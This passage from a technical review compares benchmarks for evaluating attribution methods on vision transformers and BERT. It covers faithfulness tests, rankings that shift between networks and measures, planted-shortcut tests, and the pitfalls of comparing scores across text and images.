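Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation. This test replaces random sets of pixels and records how much each replacement changes the output. It then correlates these changes with the total score of each set's pixels in the explanation. The test relies on the pixels' effects being roughly additive and on each set being large enough to affect the prediction.

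For each image, the experiment used 20 sets of 224 pixels, each set covering less than half a percent of the image. The average correlations for all methods and networks were between −0.07 and +0.09. A statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

The results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what chance alone produces for 20 pairs of unrelated numbers ($1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$). The test was therefore too noisy to judge any single explanation. It didn't separate the methods, but that doesn't show they are equally faithful. Larger sets and more repetitions might give a different result.

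#### Rankings change with the network

In the bounding-box test, the average correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods was only 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48). Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, it was 0.17. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 98% on the ResNet and 55% on that EfficientViT, below the rate for a random point. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly that the final features no longer show clearly where the object is.

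Part of the disagreement may come from the box test. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods hit the box in at least 92% of images, so differences of one or two percentage points determine much of the ranking. But a drop from 98% to 55% is too large to explain this way.

The benchmark has other limits. Nishankar and colleagues used one random seed and discarded the signs of the scores. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the effects of architecture and size are hard to separate. The benchmark also omits TransMM, so it can't settle the conflict between TransMM and AttnLRP.

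The hit rates also raise a question about the sample size. All 33 values for PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02. This pattern is expected with 50 images but very unlikely with 1,000. The values for ViT-B/16 don't show it.

### Can one average the tests?

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a CVPR workshop in 2026, combined several tests into one ranking. They compared 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a ViT-Base and the image encoder of CLIP. The data were 5,000 ImageNet images and ten medical datasets from MedMNIST, including CT scans, tissue samples and photographs of skin. They explained only correct predictions and averaged each method's rank over six measures:

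- Insertion and deletion.
- Two measures that gradually restore a blurred image, one tracking the model's confidence and the other its accuracy.
- Infidelity, which compares the change predicted by the scores with the actual change when noise is added to the image.
- Sensitivity, which measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.

Across all datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet, Grad-CAM on the ViT, and occlusion, which slides a small square over the image and records how much the output falls, on CLIP. On the ViT, SmoothGrad beat only a deliberately weak control method. CLIP's encoder is also a ViT, so training seems to matter as well as architecture, but the medical versions of the two models also came from different projects.

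The results differ widely between tests, which the average ranks don't show. These are the ImageNet results for four methods on the ViT, from Kowsar and colleagues' supplement. Guided integrated gradients adapts its integration path to the size of the gradients.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.400 |
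| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.493 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.289 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.897 |

Grad-CAM does best on the insertion test, but guided integrated gradients do twice as well on the deletion test, and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad are the most stable. The average rank depends on how much weight each measure gets.

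The supplement gives Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad the same average rank, 3.33. However, the two measures based on restoring a blurred image have identical values for every method, although one should measure confidence and the other accuracy. Counting them once changes the averages to 3.6 for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad and 3.8 for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM no longer shares first place. The main paper's table instead gives 5.17 for integrated gradients with SmoothGrad and 2.17 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's lead on the ViT is therefore uncertain for ImageNet but better supported for the medical images, where it came first in three of the five groups of datasets.

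Infidelity adds little information here. For noise $e$ and scores $\phi$, it is the average of

$$\Bigl(e^{\top}\phi - \bigl[f(x)-f(x-e)\bigr]\Bigr)^2.$$

The result depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling the scores doubles the predicted change. Kowsar and colleagues removed the original scale by rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 before the test. On ImageNet, the ViT's values all lie between 0.090 and 0.101.

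The two 2026 benchmarks give conflicting results for stability on ViT. SmoothGrad was the most stable of the methods that use input gradients in Nishankar and colleagues' test, but the least stable of all 11 methods in the other. SmoothGrad's random noise may be part of the reason. Nishankar and colleagues fixed the random seed, but if the other benchmark used new noise for each map, the maps would differ even when the image didn't.

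Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, ranked explanations of a ViT-B/16 using several tests each for properties such as faithfulness and robustness. Even tests meant to measure the same property showed little or no correlation. The faithfulness tests were also poor at distinguishing between explanation methods. Stassin and colleagues conclude that averaging the faithfulness tests doesn't produce a sound measure of faithfulness.

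### Why does Grad-CAM win some comparisons and lose others?

Grad-CAM did poorly in Chefer and colleagues' tests, in the ViT Shapley tests and in Wu and colleagues' comparison. But in two benchmarks from 2026, it had the highest hit rate on ViT-B/16 in one and the best overall rank on ViT in the other.

The studies compared Grad-CAM with partly different sets of methods. Chefer and colleagues compared it with attention and relevance-propagation methods, while Kowsar and colleagues compared it with input gradients and occlusion. Wu and colleagues included both kinds. With ten groups, Grad-CAM scored 0.11 and integrated gradients 0.16, both below even raw attention at 0.18. A method can therefore be among the best gradient methods and still score below most methods that use attention.

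How well a method does also depends on the test. Grad-CAM usually highlights one coarse area, and if that area is near the middle of the object, its peak easily lands in the box around the object. It also does well on insertion, probably because a connected piece of the object is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. It does less well on other tests, ranking fourth of 11 methods on the ViT in Kowsar and colleagues' deletion test on ImageNet. On another faithfulness measure, which removes pixels in steps, it scored 0.013 in Nishankar and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.089 for RISE.

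But the difference between localisation and faithfulness can't explain all the disagreement between tests. Chefer and colleagues' comparison with human outlines also tests localisation, and Grad-CAM scored below even raw attention there. Yet when Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the score that fell on the object, Grad-CAM led the gradient methods they tested. Whether a test counts all the pixels or just the peak can't explain this conflict either, because both tests count all of them.

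The remaining difference probably comes from the use of different versions of Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues apply it to the normalised vectors that enter the last layer. Wu and colleagues followed Chefer and colleagues' implementation, so their two poor results are not independent evidence against the method. Wall and colleagues' 144 versions show how much the choice of version can change a map. When Nishankar and colleagues reimplemented Grad-CAM for the same ViT, its average instability fell from 1.94 to 0.27. Running both sides' versions on the same images and tests would show how much of the disagreement comes from the implementation.

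## Can results on text be compared with results on images?

Two tests can rank the same attribution methods differently even on a single ViT. Comparing ViT with BERT introduces more differences, partly because researchers often test explanations of text and images in different ways.

### Removing words and asking people

This example uses the sentence "the film was not good" with the target class "negative", and assumes that "the film was" has no effect on the model. The probability of "negative" is the same as in the earlier example: 0.9 with both "not" and "good", 0.6 with only "not", 0.1 with only "good" and 0.5 with neither. The table compares three explanations on comprehensiveness, which removes the highlighted words, and sufficiency, which keeps only those words.

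| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | F1 against "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.67 |
| "not", "good" | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 | 1.00 |
| "film", "good" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness is highest for "not" alone, because removing it leaves "good" and makes the sentence positive. Sufficiency is best for "not good". If the test's cut-off is the top 20% of the words, only one word of this sentence qualifies, so no method can highlight the full phrase.

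The last column assumes that a person marked "not good" as the reason for the label. Researchers call such marked passages rationales, and the ERASER benchmark provides them for film reviews. An explanation's F1 score against a rationale measures the explanation's plausibility.

Bastings and colleagues show why this isn't enough in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. In one film review classified by BERT, the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the gradient norm, a medium score from integrated gradients, and the lowest from gradient times input and LIME. If the model has learned that Eastwood's films get good reviews, a faithful explanation should highlight the name, even though a person would be unlikely to mark it as the reason for a verdict.

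### Planted shortcut words

Bastings and colleagues therefore plant the right answer themselves, much like the backdoor test for images:

1. Add new words such as "#0" and "#1" to the vocabulary. Insert them into copies of real texts and label these copies by a fixed rule.
2. Train one model on the original data plus the copies, and another on the original data alone.
3. Check that only the model trained with the copies can classify new texts that contain the planted words.
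4. Explain this model's predictions and count how many of the planted words get the highest scores.

They used three rules to set the labels. In the simplest, a single word determines the label. In the second, that word counts only if another special word is also in the text. In the third, the order of two words determines the label. For both two-word rules, they also planted one of the two words in ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one word alone wouldn't be enough to predict it.

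BERT classified at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly, while models trained without planted words got 50%. The table shows precision for BERT, the share of planted words found when one highlights as many words as the researchers planted. SST-2 reviews average about 20 tokens, and IMDb reviews are about ten times as long.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, order | IMDb, single | IMDb, context | IMDb, order |
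|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

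The first two rows use the same gradient and differ only in how they combine 768 numbers into one. Taking the mean lets positive and negative entries cancel, which is enough to make a nearly perfect method perform badly. For integrated gradients, changing the baseline made a large difference, but increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little.

The ranking was different for an LSTM, where gradient times input found every planted word under the single-word rule. Under the two-word rules, its precision ranged from 0.35 to 0.92 and exceeded that of the gradient norm, about 0.5, in five of six cases. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

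These results come from one training run per model, and the planted words have no other meaning. A planted word is also the only evidence for the label, so it doesn't matter here that a norm can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, though it would matter in a mixed review. The test is therefore most informative about how well a method finds simple shortcuts. Such shortcuts occur in practice. For example, Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT largely ignored the rest of a film review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

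A later benchmark, *XAI-Units* (2025), also tests explanation methods with small, separate checks, which it calls unit tests after the practice in software engineering.

### Models trained for masking

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the removal test but fine-tunes a BERT-style model so that masked text falls within its training distribution. It also checks that this holds for text masked according to an explanation. The test masks the highest-scoring tokens and compares the model's performance with its performance when random tokens are masked.

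Suppose accuracy is 93% on complete texts, 88% after masking a random 20% of the tokens, and 63% after masking the top-scoring 20%. The explanation is then 25 points better than chance at that level of masking. The final score is the area between the accuracy curves for random and top-scoring masking, over all levels.

Unlike ROAR, this approach doesn't require a new model for each explanation. But it can't help with a classifier that is already in use, and neither can the training that Hase and colleagues propose.

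### Why the same score means different things

Neighbouring image patches often show parts of the same object, and any one of them may be enough to recognise it, whereas a single word can determine the label of a sentence. This difference changes the deletion score even when both explanations are perfect.

In a hypothetical example, a text and an image have ten tokens each. The language model and the vision transformer both give the target class a probability of 0.9 when all tokens are present and 0.1 when the evidence is removed. One word provides all the evidence in the text. In the image, any one of four patches provides enough evidence, so the probability falls only after all four are removed. The explanations for both models rank the relevant tokens first.

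| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The area under the curve is 0.14 for the text and 0.38 for the image. Lower is better, so the explanation of the image looks much worse, although no other order could score lower on that image.

A random order would score 0.50 on average for the text and 0.76 for the image, so the improvement over random is 0.36 for the text and 0.38 for the image. Comparing these improvements is much fairer, but it doesn't always work so well. With eight interchangeable patches instead of four, the best possible improvement for the image would be only 0.14.

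Insertion has the opposite problem. One relevant token is enough to restore the prediction for both the image and the text, so a perfect explanation scores 0.86 on each. But a random order scores 0.76 on the image, so the perfect explanation improves on it by only 0.10, compared with 0.36 on the text.

The number of classes also limits the scores. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.9, removing all the evidence lowers it by about 0.4 in a two-class sentiment model, where the neutral value is 0.5, and by almost 0.9 in an ImageNet model with a thousand classes.

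Input length also affects the comparison. IMDb reviews have about as many tokens as ViT has patches, so they are a better match than the much shorter SST-2 reviews. Even at similar lengths, a patch isn't equivalent to a word, because a patch showing a piece of fur may mean little by itself, while the word "terrible" is informative alone.

Removing parts of the input also works differently for text and images, because a standard ViT has no equivalent of BERT's [MASK] token. Dropping tokens or masking attention in both models makes removal more similar, but either model may still need training on partial inputs.

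### Signs and human labels

In a two-class sentiment model, evidence against "positive" is usually evidence for "negative". In an image model with a thousand classes, a patch that counts against "cat" could support "dog" or any other class, so its negative score gives less information about what the model detected there.

Even within one study, the sign of a score can mean different things. *Explainable AI* (Mersha and Kalita, 2026) shows a negative film review in which words such as "worst" and "lame" have negative scores. These words support the label "negative", so the sign makes sense only if the target class is "positive". In the paper's photograph of a cat, negative scores mark regions that count against the predicted class. A reader who compared the two maps without checking the target class would misunderstand one of them.

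Human annotations also differ between images and text. An object outline covers the whole dog, including its back and legs, even if the ears are enough to recognise it, whereas a rationale marks the words that show why the label is correct. The closest text equivalent to an object outline would mark every word about the film, whether or not it expresses an opinion. A ViT that uses only the ears could therefore score poorly for covering too little of the outline, while a BERT that uses only "not good" could match its rationale exactly.

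### Do rankings carry over from ViT to BERT?

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on nine image networks and five BERT-style models, using 5,000 ImageNet images and a set of film reviews. Five methods ran on both ViT and BERT: integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, TransMM and two versions of bidirectional explanations (BT), a method for transformers that three of the same researchers helped develop.

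Li and colleagues combined several measures of faithfulness. They removed the highest-scoring features first, recorded how far the prediction fell, and compared this curve with the one from removing the lowest-scoring features first. They also compared each explanation with the average explanation from several models. Their other measures included infidelity and, for images, agreement with planted patches.

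They standardised each measure within each model and added the results. The table shows these combined scores, where higher is better.

| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT, version H | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| BT, version T | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| TransMM | −1.8 | −4.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.8 | 0.3 | −5.6 | −4.1 |

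Only the order of methods within a column is meaningful, because the standardisation removes each model's original scale. Integrated gradients come last on ViT-Base and first on BERT-Base. The rank correlation is −0.2 between these two columns and −0.3 between the two Large models. Rankings agree better within a modality, with correlations of 0.6 between the two ViTs and 0.4 between the two BERTs. Five methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but I see no sign here that a ranking on images predicts one on text.

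One version of BT came first on all four ViTs, but on only one of the five text models. SmoothGrad came last on every text model, but on none of the ViTs. Li and colleagues suggest that the amount of noise is hard to tune for word embeddings, so SmoothGrad's poor results on text may be due more to the noise level than to text itself.

The protocol also differed slightly between text and images. Only images had planted patches, and Li and colleagues break down the text results for just three of the measures. They also ran LIME on the text models, where it came first on BERT-Large with 3.5, but left it out of the image comparison because it scores larger regions there. So the benchmark uses the same main methods for both, but it can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the test.

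### When a new method wins on both

Papers that introduce a method often present success on text and images as evidence that it works generally. That evidence is weaker when the text and image tests differ. Chefer and colleagues, for example, tested image explanations by masking images, but tested text explanations by comparing them with human rationales. Eggen and colleagues tested their attributions only on text.

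Mersha and Kalita's method, context-aware layer-wise integrated gradients, adds information from the middle of the network to integrated gradients. It has four steps:

1. Compute integrated gradients for the vectors at each layer, and add up the entries to get one signed score per token.
2. Compute the gradient of the target score with respect to each attention weight.
3. Multiply these gradients by the normalised token scores, average over heads and add the identity matrix.
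4. Normalise the rows and multiply the matrices across layers, as in rollout.

With $R$ for the token scores and $H$ heads, the matrix for layer $b$ in their experiments is

$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla A_h^{(b)} \odot \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(R^{(b)}\bigr).$$

This formula multiplies the gradient by the token's score, whereas TransMM multiplies it by the attention weight. A connection with almost no attention can therefore still count if increasing its weight would change the prediction. The formula also keeps negative entries, and two of them multiplied across layers give a positive number. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness at each layer, but the final scores may not. With 12 layers and 50 steps, an explanation takes about 600 forward and backward passes.

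On images, Mersha and Kalita tested a ViT pre-trained as a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct missing patches. They removed or added 5% of the patches at a time.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| Mersha and Kalita | 0.617 | 0.215 |

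For text, Mersha and Kalita used BERT and measured the overlap between the top-scoring tokens and human rationales for film reviews. Their method again came first. But the image test measures faithfulness and the text test measures plausibility, so the two results don't confirm each other. The text comparison also left out the method of Chefer and colleagues, the strongest competitor on images. Mersha and Kalita acknowledge that their evaluation on images is limited.

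*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a common protocol. It trains a network to produce explanations in one pass, using the outputs of existing methods as examples. It first removes near-duplicate examples and those that score poorly on any of ten faithfulness measures. The network learns to match the remaining explanations and, later in training, to predict how much the output of the model being explained changes when sets of tokens are missing.

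*DeepFaith* evaluates its method with the same ten measures on images, text and tables. The method had the best average rank on all twelve tasks, though occlusion tied with it on both news classification tasks. However, the same measures were used to select its training examples, which gives it an advantage over methods with other aims.

The test settings also differ for images and text. The image tests remove sets of 3,136 pixels, about 6% of a 224 × 224 image. The text tests remove ten tokens, which is at least 5% of the text for the plain transformer on IMDb, since it takes up to 200 tokens. Occlusion slides a 50-pixel window over an image but hides one word at a time in a text. Guo and colleagues tested six existing methods on both images and text. Occlusion ranked fourth among them on both tasks with DeiT, a type of ViT, and first on both tasks with a text transformer. This difference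 in rank may be due as much to the size of the hidden area as to the type of data.

*DeepFaith* used only ten samples per explanation for LIME and KernelSHAP. Yang and colleagues found almost no agreement between KernelSHAP runs on BERT even with 25 samples, so the ranks of these two methods are weak evidence of how well they could perform with more. The text models in *DeepFaith* were an LSTM and a plain transformer, not BERT.

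Guo and colleagues argue that one explanation can be optimal on all ten measures. Their proof requires that removing a set of tokens with a higher total score always has at least as large an effect. The phrase "not good" violates this requirement. Guo and colleagues use scores that are never negative, so "not" and "good" together must score at least as high as "not" alone. But removing both words lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.4, while removing only "not" lowers it by 0.8.

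### Sound comparisons

Rankings of explanation methods are safer to compare than raw scores, but only when each ranking comes from one fixed protocol. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* found that changing the network, dataset or evaluation protocol can produce very different rankings. To test whether integrated gradients work better relative to TransMM on text than on images, one would run both methods on both ViT and BERT, with the same measure, the same share of tokens removed at each step and models trained on partial inputs.

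Every result should also come with the score of a random order. In Li and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.628 and integrated gradients 0.709 when the highest-scoring pixels went first. A random order scored 0.599, so Grad-CAM improved on it by only 0.03, compared with 0.11 for integrated gradients.

If we measure the gap between the results of removing the lowest-scored parts of the input first and removing the highest-scored parts first, a random order scores about zero for both text and images. On the same ResNet-50, random scores got 0.008, integrated gradients 0.377 and Grad-CAM 0.424. But the highest possible score can still differ between text and images. In the example with ten tokens, a perfect explanation would score 0.72 for the text and 0.48 for the image.

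The most direct comparison uses planted evidence, because the correct answer is then known for both text and images. The task must be hard enough to separate the methods. Li and colleagues' planted patches were so easy to find in the ResNet-50 that all three methods scored at least 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.078 for random scores. Bastings and colleagues' two-word rules separated methods much better. An image version could use two coloured patches whose left-to-right order determines the class. Researchers could then measure the share of planted tokens that each method finds in ViT and BERT, using texts of about 196 tokens so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed in both.
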